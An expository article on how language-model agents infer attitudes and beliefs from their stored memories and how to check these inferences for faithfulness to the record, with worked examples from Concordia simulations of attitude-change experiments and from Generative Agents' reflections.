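# Inferring an Agent's Attitudes and Beliefs from Its Memories with Language Models, and Checking Them Against the Record

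## What is inferred, from what, and what it means to be faithful

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose actions one step at a time. The program sends the model a prompt describing the situation, the model writes what to do next, and the program carries it out and includes the outcome in the next prompt. Companies use such agents to answer email and write software, and social scientists use them as simulated people who chat, make plans and take part in re-creations of psychology experiments.

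The model's parameters normally stay fixed while the agent runs, so anything the agent needs to remember long-term must be stored outside the model, usually as text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lists the forms this text takes in current designs, including streams of episodes, reflective notes, distilled lessons and libraries of skills. Some of these are logs of events, and some already contain conclusions. The term "source record" refers only to the logs, meaning everything stored about what the agent, or the person it stands for, saw, did or said, before any interpretation.

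Some designs ask the model, before the agent acts, what the agent feels about a given person or believes about a given task. The model answers from a few entries of the record, and its answer, the inferred state, goes into the prompt that produces the action. Nobody entered that state into the agent or observed it. Whether it is a fair reading of the record depends on how one defines "fair".

### From the record to an action

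A record soon grows too long to paste into every prompt, so the program selects. The usual method is a search by similarity. A second model converts each entry into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program converts the query in the same way and scores each entry $m$ against the query $q$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

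$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The few highest-scoring entries, called the retrieved memories, go into the prompt. The score measures how similar each entry is to the query, but not whether the chosen entries are typical of the rest.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, write $M$ for the store and $M(x)$ for the part retrieved for a task $x$. Slightly simplified, the agent's output is then $y=\pi_\theta([x;M(x)])$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its fixed parameters and the brackets mean that the program joins the texts into one prompt. Inferring a state splits this single call into two:

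$$s=\pi_\theta([q;M(q)]),\qquad a=\pi_\theta([x;s])$$

Here $q$ asks about a named thing, $s$ is the inferred state and $a$ is the action. In this bare version, $a$ cannot depend on anything $s$ leaves out. Real designs usually put more into the second prompt. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of this type to re-run classic psychology experiments with simulated participants. The chain retrieves three memories for each topic a participant might have a view on.

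A wrong state in the middle of the chain can cause serious errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test situations for agent errors, describes an agent that had to notify several users about invalid passwords. The agent tried to switch from its chat with Mike Chen to one with Mark Johnson, but the switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors like this can accumulate, because each update of the agent's picture of its surroundings depends partly on the previous one.

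The inferred states are attitudes and beliefs. An attitude is an evaluative stance toward a named thing, such as disliking the morning bus. A belief is a proposition about a named thing that the agent holds to be true, such as that the morning bus leaves at ten past eight. Psychologists define attitude more narrowly than everyday speech does. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, quotes a widely used definition from Eagly and Chaiken: a tendency that people express by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". The prompts that Matyas and colleagues wrote are broader and include opinions, feelings, preferences and dispositions. Including opinions makes attitudes harder to distinguish from beliefs, because an opinion such as "the colleague is unreliable" is an evaluation phrased as a statement of fact.

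A belief can be false and still be correctly attributed to the agent, which can confuse a checker in a way that attitudes mostly do not. Suppose the agent read an out-of-date timetable that listed the bus at ten past eight, and the bus now leaves at eight. The inferred state "believes that the bus leaves at ten past eight" is still a correct report of what the agent has reason to believe. A checker who marks it wrong is judging whether the belief is true instead of whether the agent has reason to hold it.

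### Three standards and two measures

Researchers use "faithful" in several senses. In work on summarisation, such as *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a summary is faithful if the source document supports its content. Zhao and colleagues give the word a causal meaning, by which an agent uses its experience faithfully if changing the experience changes its behaviour. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of model errors, uses it only for following the user's instructions. The first two senses also apply to inferred states, but the summarisation sense has two versions here because the source could be either the few entries in the prompt or the agent's whole record.

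That leaves three standards to keep apart:

- Retrieved support: a reader who had only the retrieved memories would agree that they warrant the state.
- Record support: a reader who had the whole source record would agree.
- Responsiveness: the state would change if the relevant memories changed.

Two simple ratios make the support standards measurable. Divide the state into separate claims, and then:

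$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant records reflected}}{\text{all relevant records}}$$

Precision falls when the model writes more than its source supports, and coverage falls when the state omits material relevant to the question.

An invented example shows how an inference can meet one standard and fail another. A simulated office worker has ten memories of a colleague, Dana. In three, the worker complains that Dana was late for a Monday meeting, a budget call and a client visit. In five, the worker praises Dana for dependable work, such as finishing a report two days early and covering for a sick teammate. The last two are about Dana's new desk and how she takes her coffee. While the worker waits in a meeting room, the program searches for memories of Dana arriving at meetings and retrieves the three about lateness.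 The model then writes that the worker "finds the colleague unreliable".

This reading is reasonable given only the retrieved memories, because all three point the same way and nothing else in the prompt counts against it. A reader with all ten entries would reject it, because five of them describe someone the worker can rely on. The following table scores this state and three alternatives the model might have written. Coverage is out of eight because the entries about the desk and the coffee are irrelevant.

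| Inferred state (invented) | Precision, three retrieved memories | Precision, all ten memories | Coverage of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Dana unreliable | 1/1 | 0/1 | 3/8 |
| Is annoyed by Dana's lateness | 1/1 | 1/1 | 3/8 |
| Values Dana's work but is annoyed by her lateness | 1/2 | 2/2 | 8/8 |
| Values Dana's work, is annoyed by her lateness and suspects that she is looking for another job | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/8 |

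Precision alone is a poor guide, because "Is annoyed by Dana's lateness" has perfect precision on either source but leaves out most of what the worker has recorded about Dana. The third state is the best summary of the record, but its precision is only one in two on the retrieved memories. A model that wrote it from those three entries would have guessed, correctly, that the worker values Dana's work. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in the output is true but the model reached them by bad reasoning or without evidence in its training data. They count it as a failure because an answer that is right by coincidence gives no reason to trust the next one. The same reasoning applies here, with the retrieved memories in place of the training data.

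Comparing the columns also helps to locate a fault. If the retrieved memories don't support the state, the model has misread its prompt. If they support it but the full record does not, the fault is in the search, and a better model given the same memories would probably write the same sentence.

The ratios are less exact than they look. "Unreliable" could count as one claim or as two (often late, and not to be trusted with work), and the choice changes the precision. Coverage weights all memory entries equally, though one memory of Dana falsifying an invoice should outweigh five of Dana submitting reports on time. Published precision and coverage figures are comparable only if the studies used the same counting rules.

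Testing for responsiveness requires changing the memories and running the prompt again. If the three memories of lateness are replaced with three of Dana arriving on time, "unreliable" should go away. If it stays, the word came from somewhere else, perhaps the worker's personality description or a tendency the model learned in training. Replacing the memory about the coffee should not change the state. Zhao and colleagues run this type of test on agents that reuse experience from earlier tasks. They shuffle the steps of past episodes, swap in irrelevant ones, or overwrite stored lessons with meaningless characters, and then measure task performance.

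One of their comparisons shows why such a test should not rely on removal alone. In a system that gave the agent distilled lessons but no raw episodes, removing the lessons lowered success rates, but corrupting them or replacing them with filler made hardly any difference. An experimenter who had tried only removal would have concluded that the agent was using what the lessons said. A test for inferred states therefore has to change the content of the memories and keep everything else about the prompt the same.

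Where the change is made also matters. If five more memories of praise are added to Dana's record, the search for late arrivals will still return the same three entries, so the state won't change. The model may therefore respond to changes in its prompt while the agent as a whole does not respond to changes in its record. Responding to changes also doesn't guarantee that the memories support the state, since a model that wrote "adores Dana" after every late arrival and "despises Dana" after every punctual one would pass the test each time.

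### Believable, true and faithful

An inferred state is believable if it seems natural to an observer. "Finds Dana unreliable" is believable because people do come to such conclusions after three late arrivals, and a sharp remark when Dana finally walks in would look like good characterisation. It seems natural regardless of the five memories of praise, which the observer may never see. Li and colleagues define hallucinations as "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses". Since hallucinations are plausible by this definition, the fact that a state is believable does little to rule them out.

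An inferred state can be faithful to the record without being true. If the office clock ran twenty minutes fast, Dana was never late, but "is annoyed by Dana's lateness" would still be faithful to the mistaken record. A state can also be true but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues found cases of this in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described the selection of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one machine summary both correctly gave it as 2016.

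Maynez and colleagues would not count such an addition as an error if it came from background knowledge and was factual, although more than 90% of the added material in their sample, from the systems of that time, was wrong. Their standard makes sense for news, where anyone can look up the date of an election, but it is harder to apply to a simulated worker. No fact outside the record could establish whether the worker suspects Dana of job-hunting, so none could justify adding that suspicion. If Dana were a real person, facts about Dana's punctuality might be background knowledge, but what the worker feels about it would still have to come from the worker's record.

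### Contradicting the record and adding to it

Most classifications of unfaithful output start from Maynez and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic errors misuse material in the source, and extrinsic errors add material that a reader could not infer from it. In an example from *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), a document mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic error, and one that adds a flood the document never mentions contains an extrinsic error.

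Later papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Ji and colleagues, as reported by Li and colleagues, call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified against the source. One machine summary called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the words come from the article, though the article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Under the later definition it would be extrinsic. Zhang and colleagues use "extrinsic" in a third sense, for content that is unfaithful to external, verifiable information. Because usage varies, it is safer to say whether a state contradicts the record or adds to it.

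Confabulation is a case of adding in which an inferred state has content with no basis in the source record. The suspicion that Dana is looking for another job is an example.

Overgeneralisation, which stretches one or a few events into a broad or lasting disposition, can either add to the memories or contradict them, depending on which ones the checker has. In the earlier example, the three retrieved memories all record late arrivals. "Finds Dana unreliable" doesn't conflict with them, but it adds a breadth that the model supplied. It does contradict the full set of ten memories, because five of them count against it. A report that an agent's states "rarely contradict its memories" therefore means little unless readers know which memories the checker had. The degree of certainty also matters, since "is starting to wonder whether Dana is reliable" is a much smaller step from three late arrivals,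 and many readers would accept it.

Omission fits neither category. The statement "Is annoyed by Dana's lateness" doesn't contradict the record or add to it, but an agent that acted on it alone might still treat Dana badly. Only a measure of coverage would detect what the statement leaves out.

These categories are also harder to apply to attitudes than to summaries. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. That exemption is modest for a news summary, but it covers nearly everything for an attitude, since a log of events seldom contains the attitude explicitly. Suppose an entry reads, "Dana arrived twenty minutes late. The worker closed the laptop and left the room." One careful reader infers annoyance, and another supposes that the worker had a train to catch. Support for an attitude comes in degrees, and competent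 judges may disagree because the record is ambiguous, not because they were careless.

### Is there an attitude for the inference to match?

So far we have compared an inferred state with a record. A reader might think it better to compare the inferred attitude with the one the agent actually has, but psychologists disagree about whether even people have attitudes in that sense.

Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, holds that many attitudes exist in memory before anyone asks about them. He describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it, stored like any other knowledge, with some links stronger than others. The main evidence comes from experiments that don't ask participants what they think. In evaluative priming, participants see the name of an object and then classify an adjective as positive or negative.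 They answer faster when their evaluation of the object matches the adjective, and the effect is stronger for objects toward which they have strong attitudes. In another experiment, participants who had earlier rated the attractiveness of a set of faces had more trouble noticing slight alterations to the photographs than participants who had estimated the people's heights, apparently because a stored evaluation interfered.

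Schwarz takes the opposite position, that people form evaluative judgments when they need them, from whatever information comes to mind. On this view, an attitude looks stable because people draw on similar information each time. The evidence is that evaluations change easily with context. In one study, the same photographs of Black faces drew more negative automatic responses when shown against an urban street than against a church interior. People also automatically evaluate objects they have never encountered before, for which they can have no stored attitude.

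Fazio argues that the background in the photographs changes what viewers take the object to be, rather than their attitude toward it. Fazio also argues from regress. If someone constructs an attitude toward a new car from its features, those features must already have some value for that person. If those values are also constructed, they need further values to build on, and at some point one of them has to come from memory. It also seems odd that a mind would work out that something is good and keep no trace of the result, since a child who first adds two and two by counting soon remembers that the answer is four.

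The two positions partly overlap. Fazio accepts that people construct attitudes toward things that are new to them or that they are indifferent to. Schwarz accepts that people may remember an earlier evaluation and use it as one input to a new one. Schwarz also argues that no experiment can decide between "having" and "constructing" attitudes, because both sides can accommodate every finding. He prefers construction because it is more parsimonious.

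Schwarz's account describes this type of agent almost literally. The information that comes to mind is the set of retrieved memories, and the program forms the judgment when it runs the prompt. The account also predicts Dana's case. When the information someone can recall supports both favourable and unfavourable judgments, different parts of it may come to mind on different occasions, and the attitude will be unstable. The agent judges Dana unreliable after a search about meetings and a model colleague after a search about reports the next morning. Designers can move an agent toward Fazio's account by saving each inferred attitude and including it in the next prompt, as Matyas and colleagues do. They note that the verbal theories leave the modeller to choose between stored and constructed attitudes.

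A third view comes from Daryl Bem, who proposed in a 1972 passage quoted by Fazio that people come to know their own attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances, much as an outsider would. Bem thought this happens to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". A 1981 experiment by Chaiken and Baldwin supports this condition. They worded a questionnaire so that some participants reported many environmentally friendly acts and others reported few. This changed how participants described their own attitudes, but only among those whose earlier answers had been inconsistent. A language model inferring an agent's attitude from a log is always in the position of Bem's outsider. Its prompt contains no internal cues unless the designers have stored an earlier evaluation or written feelings into the memories.

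An inferred attitude can be wrong even if no hidden attitude lies behind the model's answer, because the record may not support it. A reader can judge whether ten entries warrant "finds Dana unreliable" by comparing them with that sentence, just as a reader can tell that a summary misstates an article without knowing what its author had in mind. Responsiveness does not require a hidden attitude either, since it compares two outputs with each other.

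Requiring support from the record rules out some states but seldom leaves only one. Dana's record fits "values her work but is annoyed by her lateness" and "is fond of Dana and has stopped expecting her on time" about equally well. A checker can reject "unreliable" but has no basis for choosing between these two.

Schwarz's account also suggests a partial defence of the worker in the meeting room. Schwarz argues that evaluation exists to guide present action and should give more weight to experience from similar situations. Someone waiting for Dana has good reason to think of the other times Dana was late. On that view, the search worked properly when it returned those three memories, and "is annoyed at having to wait for Dana again" would have been a fair state to infer. The model's mistake was to phrase a passing reaction as a settled judgment of character, which only the whole record could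 support.

When the agent represents a real person, the inference can also aim to match that person's own answers. But if Schwarz is right about how much evaluations shift with question order and setting, the same person may give different answers about Dana on two different days, so a mismatch with either is weak evidence that the inference was wrong.

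## How one prompt chain turns memories into attitudes and beliefs

Matyas and colleagues built their simulated participants with Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations in which language models play people. A program called the Game Master describes the surroundings to participants and decides what happens when they try to act. Participants receive observations and submit actions as English sentences. Every model call in the study used Gemma 3, whose weights Google has made public.

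*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library. The library builds each agent from components, modules that each hold a short text about one aspect of the agent or its circumstances, such as its plan or its hunger. A component typically searches the agent's memory and has the model summarise the results. The program joins these texts, in the simplest case end to end, and the model generates the action from them alone, so they replace the single inferred state in the two-call chain described earlier. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with the same division of labour, in which any number of context components supply text and exactly one acting component turns it into an action.

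Matyas and colleagues modelled three theories of attitude change. One is cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people find conflict among their own thoughts and actions uncomfortable and adjust something to remove it. In the version for this theory, four components interpret the agent's memories at each step, which covers two minutes of simulated time. The version for Bem's theory has no Attitudes or Beliefs component. A dash in the table means that Matyas and colleagues describe no storage.

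| Component | Input | Output | Kept for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | All memories and the current time | A few sentences on the current situation | – |
| Attitudes | All memories, the situation summary, three memories per topic | Three evaluative stances | The stances, in a ledger |
| Beliefs | The last ten minutes of memories, the situation summary, three memories per person or thing | Three statements of fact | – |
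| Cognitive dissonance | The last fifteen minutes of memories and the other three outputs | A new thought, or "Nothing notable" | The thought, in the agent's memory |

If each ledger lookup takes one call, a single action can require nineteen calls to the model: one for the summary, eight for attitudes, four for beliefs, five to find and resolve a conflict, and one for the action itself. Most of those calls use text that an earlier call produced.

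### What is in the memory to begin with

The program first creates a childhood for each participant. It gives the model a birth cohort and personality scores, and the model writes formative memories at various ages to match them. The program then discards the scores, so the assigned personality can affect the agent's behaviour only through those memories.

Many of these entries already contain interpretation. In one, a participant named Elodie remembers getting her first full-time teaching job at 23, feeling fulfilled, and knowing she had found her calling. A model that later writes "Elodie loves teaching" would be paraphrasing the end of that entry and inferring very little.

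Matyas and colleagues also wrote some memories by hand. In an experiment where participants rate consumer products, each participant receives an entry recording that they have no ethical concerns about the study and find the experimenter "genuine and trustworthy". The researchers added it because earlier participants repeatedly became suspicious of the manufacturers behind the study. The entry has the same "[observation]" tag that the program puts on events, but it records an attitude, so it does not strictly belong in the source record, which excludes interpretation. The search still treats it like any other memory, and a state that repeats it will look well supported even though the researchers supplied the conclusion.

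### From a situation to three attitudes

The chain begins with the Behaviors component, which prompts the model for a chronological account of the agent's situation, including what has just happened and what decisions are open. The model must leave out personality traits, apparently to keep the description of the situation separate from that of the person, which other components supply. Every later step depends on this summary, so if it omits that the experimenter looked stressed, that stress is less likely to become a topic.

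The program then has the model list three things in the situation about which the agent "likely has attitudes", preferring concrete objects and current activities. Concrete topics are easier to search for than abstract ones and more likely to matter in the next two minutes. However, the prompt requires exactly three topics. If a participant is sitting in a bare waiting room, the third might be the chair, and the chain will still produce a stance toward it.

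For each topic, the program gives the model a multiple-choice question on whether the topic refers to "the same thing" as any in a list of previously inferred attitudes. If the model picks a match, the program copies the old stance into the next prompt as the agent's existing attitude. Without this step, "the peg task" and "turning the pegs" could receive unrelated attitudes, and an agent's feelings could reverse every two minutes depending on which memories the search returned.

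The model can match two topics that are different or miss a match between two that are the same. In the invented office worker example, the ledger might hold "is annoyed" under the topic "waiting for Dana". If the model matches that topic to "Dana", annoyance at one delay becomes the starting point for the worker's attitude to Dana as a person. If the model fails to match "Dana" with "my colleague Dana", the worker ends up with two separate attitudes to the same person, which can come to differ. The line copied into the prompt gives only the agent's name, the topic and the stance, not how many memories the stance rested on or how old they were.

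Next, the program retrieves the three memories most relevant to the topic and prompts the model for the agent's current attitude. The answer must be a "clear, definitive statement", "without modal adverbs" (such as "probably" and "perhaps"), and concrete enough to guide what the agent does next. These requirements are there because language models often hedge when the evidence is mixed, and a hedged answer such as "may perhaps find the task a little dull" adds little useful information to the action prompt.

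But hedges also show readers that the evidence is thin. Under this instruction, three vague memories and three emphatic ones should produce statements of about the same confidence. The model can still just barely express a tentative state, as in "is starting to wonder whether Dana is reliable", which contains no modal adverb but is hardly definitive. The prompt also doesn't let the model answer that the memories reveal no attitude. Of all the instructions in the chain, the one against hedging looks the most likely to cause overgeneralisation, because it conflicts directly with the requirement that a state be no more certain than its evidence.

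Matyas and colleagues print two versions of the instruction without explaining the difference, so anyone reproducing the component has to choose between them. The version that bans modal adverbs starts "Based on the above", and "the above" would include the old stance from the ledger. The version in their worked example, about a participant named Nigel, starts "Based solely on these memories" and does not mention modal adverbs. The second wording is better for faithfulness because it limits the model to the retrieved memories and leaves it free to hedge.

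The program saves the stance in the ledger, then calls the model once more to reduce each of the three stances to a short, simple sentence, which keeps the action prompt compact. In the printed example, the prompt for this step contains the stances but not the memories behind them, so the model cannot check whether a qualification it drops was important. Because the ledger keeps the longer wording, a later step may start from a more nuanced attitude than the one the agent has just acted on.

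### Three beliefs about what is at hand

The Beliefs component works similarly but with a narrower focus. The model uses the summary and the last ten minutes of memories to name three "focal entities", the people, objects or tasks the agent is dealing with at that moment. The program retrieves three memories about each, and the model writes one piece of knowledge that would be active in the agent's mind. It may be a fact about the entity, something the agent has done to it, or something the agent has noticed about it. One sample answer in the prompt is that the agent finds the current work difficult, which could just as well be an attitude, so the two components overlap.

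To guard against overgeneralisation, the prompt includes a warning in capitals against broad self-concepts such as "is an honest person" and an instruction to keep to immediate facts. Given three memories of small kindnesses, a model can easily write that the agent is a kind person, which goes beyond the memories and has little bearing on the next two minutes. The warning covers only statements about the agent, so only the general instruction about immediate facts discourages a judgement of someone else, such as "Dana is unreliable". The attitude prompt has no equivalent warning.

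The printed example follows Jin, a participant in the product-rating study. Jin's recent memory has five entries, all timed 14:00: Jin arrives; the experimenter greets Jin and hands over consent forms; the experimenter explains the study and Jin agrees to take part; Jin finds the experimenter trustworthy; and Jin signs the forms.

| Focal entity | Retrieved memories | Belief, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
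| The experimenter | Greeting, trust, explanation | The experimenter explained that the study collects feedback for manufacturers |
| The consent forms | Signing, greeting, trust | By signing the forms, Jin agreed to take part |
| The research study | Explanation, arrival, trust | Taking part will earn Jin one of the products |

These are modest inferences. The beliefs about the experimenter and the study restate the explanation almost word for word. The belief about the forms adds a little, because Jin had already agreed before signing and the idea that a signature means consent comes from general knowledge. Few readers would object to it. The three searches returned nine memories, but only five different ones, which were all the memories recorded at 14:00. All three searches returned the entry about trust, which the researchers wrote by hand. None of the beliefs repeats it, perhaps because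 the prompt steers the model toward facts.

The example also contains an error. When the program moves on to the consent forms, the prompt's heading correctly names them as the current focal entity, but the instruction below it still refers twice to "the experimenter". The same thing happens with the research study. The general template has a placeholder in both places where the instruction names the entity, so the name should have changed. The error may have come from the program or from the preparation of the printed example.

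Both answers are still about the right entity, so the model apparently relied on the heading and the retrieved memories and ignored the mistaken name. Someone who read only the three finished beliefs would therefore have no reason to suspect that two of the prompts contradicted themselves. On another run, the model might have followed the instruction literally and written a second belief about the experimenter, leaving Jin with no belief about the forms.

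The same prompt requires something the agent knows from its own history with the entity. Jin met the experimenter within the same minute and has no such history. The model sensibly answered with facts from the present. To meet the requirement, it would have had to invent a past, so the instruction encourages confabulation whenever the agent meets someone new.

### What the model has in front of it when it acts

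The program now assembles the prompt for the agent's action. It starts with fixed role-playing instructions, which describe the exercise as a serious social science experiment and tell the model to respond as a person like the agent would. The program then adds the situation summary, the attitudes, the beliefs and the output of the dissonance component, and ends with a question about what the agent would do for the next two minutes. The model writes a specific activity, the Game Master decides how it turns out, and the outcome goes into memory for the next step.

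By this point the inferred states are stated without their evidence, so "Jin knows that the experimenter explained the study" has the same form as a stance built on three doubtful memories. The situation summary offers some protection because it brings in recent events separately. If the office worker's attitudes include "finds Dana unreliable" but the summary includes Dana's having just arrived early with the finished report, the model can weigh that event against the attitude. Older events that would correct the attitude are less likely to appear, since the summary is mainly about the present.

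In their original description of Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend storing the component texts with each action so that a person can audit them. If an action was unreasonable given those texts, the auditor blames the model. If it was reasonable, the auditor blames the components and adjusts them to find the source. A sharp remark to Dana is reasonable for someone who finds her unreliable, so the auditor would examine the Attitudes component. The auditor would also need the three retrieved memories to tell whether the model misread them or the search retrieved the wrong ones.

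### Priya and the five-dollar favour

The dissonance component, unlike the others, is meant to change the agent's mind. The best example comes from a re-creation of a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which participants did a boring task and then received either one dollar or twenty to tell someone it was interesting. Those paid one dollar rated the task as more interesting. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching text on the theory, explains that someone who lies for one dollar has no good reason for having lied, and can remove the discomfort by deciding that the task was fairly interesting after all. In the re-creation, Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to five and 200 dollars to allow for modern prices.

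Priya, a simulated participant, has spent half an hour turning 48 pegs and has agreed, for five dollars, to tell the next participant, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. In the Attitudes component's output, she finds the task boring, feels sympathy for the experimenter and thinks five dollars is too little. In the Beliefs component's output, she believes that the study is about reactions to repetitive tasks, that she should cooperate with people in authority, and that five dollars "is not enough to make her refuse a reasonable request".

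Much of this was already in her memory. The experimental script inserts entries in which the participant finds the task "tedious and somewhat boring" and considers five dollars a very small amount. Two of the three attitudes nearly restate those entries, though one omits "somewhat". The third, sympathy, is more of an inference, since the script describes the experimenter only as seeming stressed and needing help because a colleague is sick. The belief about cooperating with authority is a standing principle, and it appeared despite the instruction to stick to immediate facts.

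The program gives these states to the model and asks whether any of them conflict. The prompt defines two thoughts or actions as conflicting if the opposite of one would follow from the other. It excludes accidental failures and mixed feelings, such as wanting to relax while feeling anxious. Without these two exclusions, the model could find conflict in almost any human situation. The prompt also excludes actions under a "significant external reward or force". This last exclusion builds the theory's prediction into the prompt, because it implies that 200 dollars should prevent dissonance and five dollars should not. Any difference in results between the two payments will therefore partly reflect the instruction.

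For Priya, the model lists two conflicts. The first, between finding the task boring and agreeing to call it enjoyable, is the one the experiment was designed to create. The second, between thinking five dollars is too little and accepting the money, is doubtful. The belief about refusing a reasonable request is oddly worded, but its most natural meaning is that low pay is no reason to refuse, which would already resolve this conflict.

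Once the model confirms a conflict, the program adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the conflict is causing psychological discomfort, and the model proposes three ways to relieve it. Priya could convince herself that five dollars is a fair price, decide that helping a stressed experimenter matters more than the money, or exaggerate how much she enjoyed the task. The model then chooses one, guided by a reminder that "people tend to rationalize their past actions rather than admit they were wrong". Without the reminder, a model might well have Priya go back to Bob and tell the truth, which wouldn't help test the theory. But the reminder also biases the choice toward whichever option departs from what the agent has felt so far.

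The model picks the fair price. A final call turns the choice into a new belief or attitude about specific things, with no actions or sweeping generalisations. Excluding actions helps because an action stored in memory could later look like something that had happened. The result is "Priya thinks that $5 is a reasonable amount for a quick favor". The program writes this into Priya's memory with the tag "[thought]" and copies it into the action prompt under the heading "Recent thoughts".

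This thought is about the money, and Priya's view of the peg task is unchanged. The 1959 participants changed their minds about the task itself, so her example shows how the component works but does not on its own reproduce the classic effect. The thought also contradicts the opinion of five dollars in her memories. This is intended, because the component simulates a change of attitude, but it causes a difficulty at the next step, when the thought is one of the memories.

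### How an inference becomes evidence for the next one

The ledger creates one feedback loop. Write $s_t(k)$ for the stance toward topic $k$ at step $t$, $R_t(k)$ for the three memories retrieved at that step, and $q_k$ for the question about the topic. Whenever the model finds a match in the ledger, the new stance is

$$s_t(k)=\pi_\theta([q_k;\,s_{t-1}(k);\,R_t(k)])$$

If the search returns the same three memories as before, the prompt contains those memories plus a sentence the model derived from them. Treating that sentence as additional evidence counts the memories twice.

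Suppose an agent is at first equally likely to trust or distrust the experimenter, and three memories make distrust twice as likely as trust. Rereading the same memories should leave the odds at 2 to 1. If each earlier conclusion counts as fresh evidence, however, the odds double at every step and reach 32 to 1 by the fifth, which is ten minutes of simulated time. Matyas and colleagues do not measure whether Gemma 3 does anything like this. It would also be hard to notice, because the ban on modal adverbs means the first statement has to sound as definite as the fifth.

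The stored thought creates the other loop, and it can return in several ways. It stays within the Beliefs component's ten-minute window for about five steps and the dissonance component's fifteen-minute window for about seven. It can appear in the situation summary at any time, since that prompt covers all memories and requires the agent's "most recent thoughts and expressed views". A search for memories about the payment may also retrieve it as one of the three memories from which the model infers an attitude.

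The tag shows where the entry came from, but the attitude prompt doesn't tell the model to give thoughts less weight than observations. The tag is also easy to lose. Suppose the program retrieves Priya's thought and the model infers that she considers the payment fair. That stance goes into the ledger without a tag and returns at the next step as her existing attitude. This joins the two loops, and the ledger no longer shows that her opinion began as a way of escaping discomfort.

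There is a good case for both loops, because people remember their conclusions, and a participant who forgot each change of mind within two minutes would be a poor model of attitude change. Designs that store reflections have a similar loop for a similar reason. During the peg experiment, however, Matyas and colleagues' program repeatedly gives each participant survey questions about the task and keeps the answers out of memory so that the measurement does not affect later behaviour. It does store the inferred attitudes, although they are also answers to questions about what the participant feels.

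Because of the loops, a stored thought or ledger entry cannot count as independent support in a faithfulness check. If Priya's later attitude is "finds five dollars fair", a checker who sees only the retrieved memories may find a sentence that supports it exactly. But her source record contains only the offer and her acceptance, and the only opinion of the money the researchers gave her was that it was very small.

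## Other designs: cited reflections, opinions with confidence scores, and competing conclusions

The ledger in Matyas and colleagues' simulations keeps each stance without its evidence. Other designs may keep a conclusion along with the entries it was based on, a score for how firmly the agent holds it, rival conclusions, or a sentence copied from the record. What a design keeps determines how much a person can check without running the agent again.

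### Reflections that cite their evidence

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by an early version of ChatGPT. The system records whatever a character does or notices in a dated list of sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The characters generalised poorly when they had only these events to draw on. When a user asked a student character, Klaus Mueller, to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he saw often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore had the model periodically write more general statements, called reflections, and stored them in the same list. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

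When an event enters the list, the model scores its poignancy from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Tidying a room scored 2, and asking a crush out on a date scored 8. When the scores of the latest events add up to more than 150, the program gives the model the 100 most recent entries and has it write the three most important general questions that could be answered from them. This happened two or three times per simulated day. The program then uses each question as a search query. From the results, the model writes five insights and lists the numbers of the entries that support each one, for example that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The program stores each insight with pointers to those entries.

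The threshold depends more on how dramatic events are than on how much evidence they provide. It takes 76 new events rated 2 to trigger reflection, but only 19 rated 8. The model must also produce five insights even if the search returns little, and its questions can assume what the insights are supposed to establish. For example, one sample question is what topic Klaus is passionate about, and a search on it will return the closest matches even if he isn't passionate about anything.

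Citations make a stance easier to check. If "Dana is unreliable" cites three late arrivals, a checker can read those entries and judge the inference. But the model cites only supporting evidence, so the list would omit five other entries that praise Dana. Citations therefore make precision easier to measure, but not coverage. The model also writes the citations itself, and it may list entries that fit the insight but played no part in producing it.

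Later searches also return reflections, and the program numbers them like any other entry. In the prompt that Park and colleagues print, entry 2 is a reflection from an earlier round, that Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification. It appears to be one of the four entries cited as evidence of his dedication. Over time the reflections form a tree, with events at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. An invented tree about Dana shows how far the top statements can drift from the events.

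| Reflection (invented) | What it cites | Different events underneath |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dana is often late | Monday meeting, budget call, client visit | 3 |
| B. Dana does not value other people's time | Monday meeting, client visit | 2 |
| C. Dana is unreliable | A and B | 3 |
| D. The worker's colleagues are unreliable | B and C | 3 |

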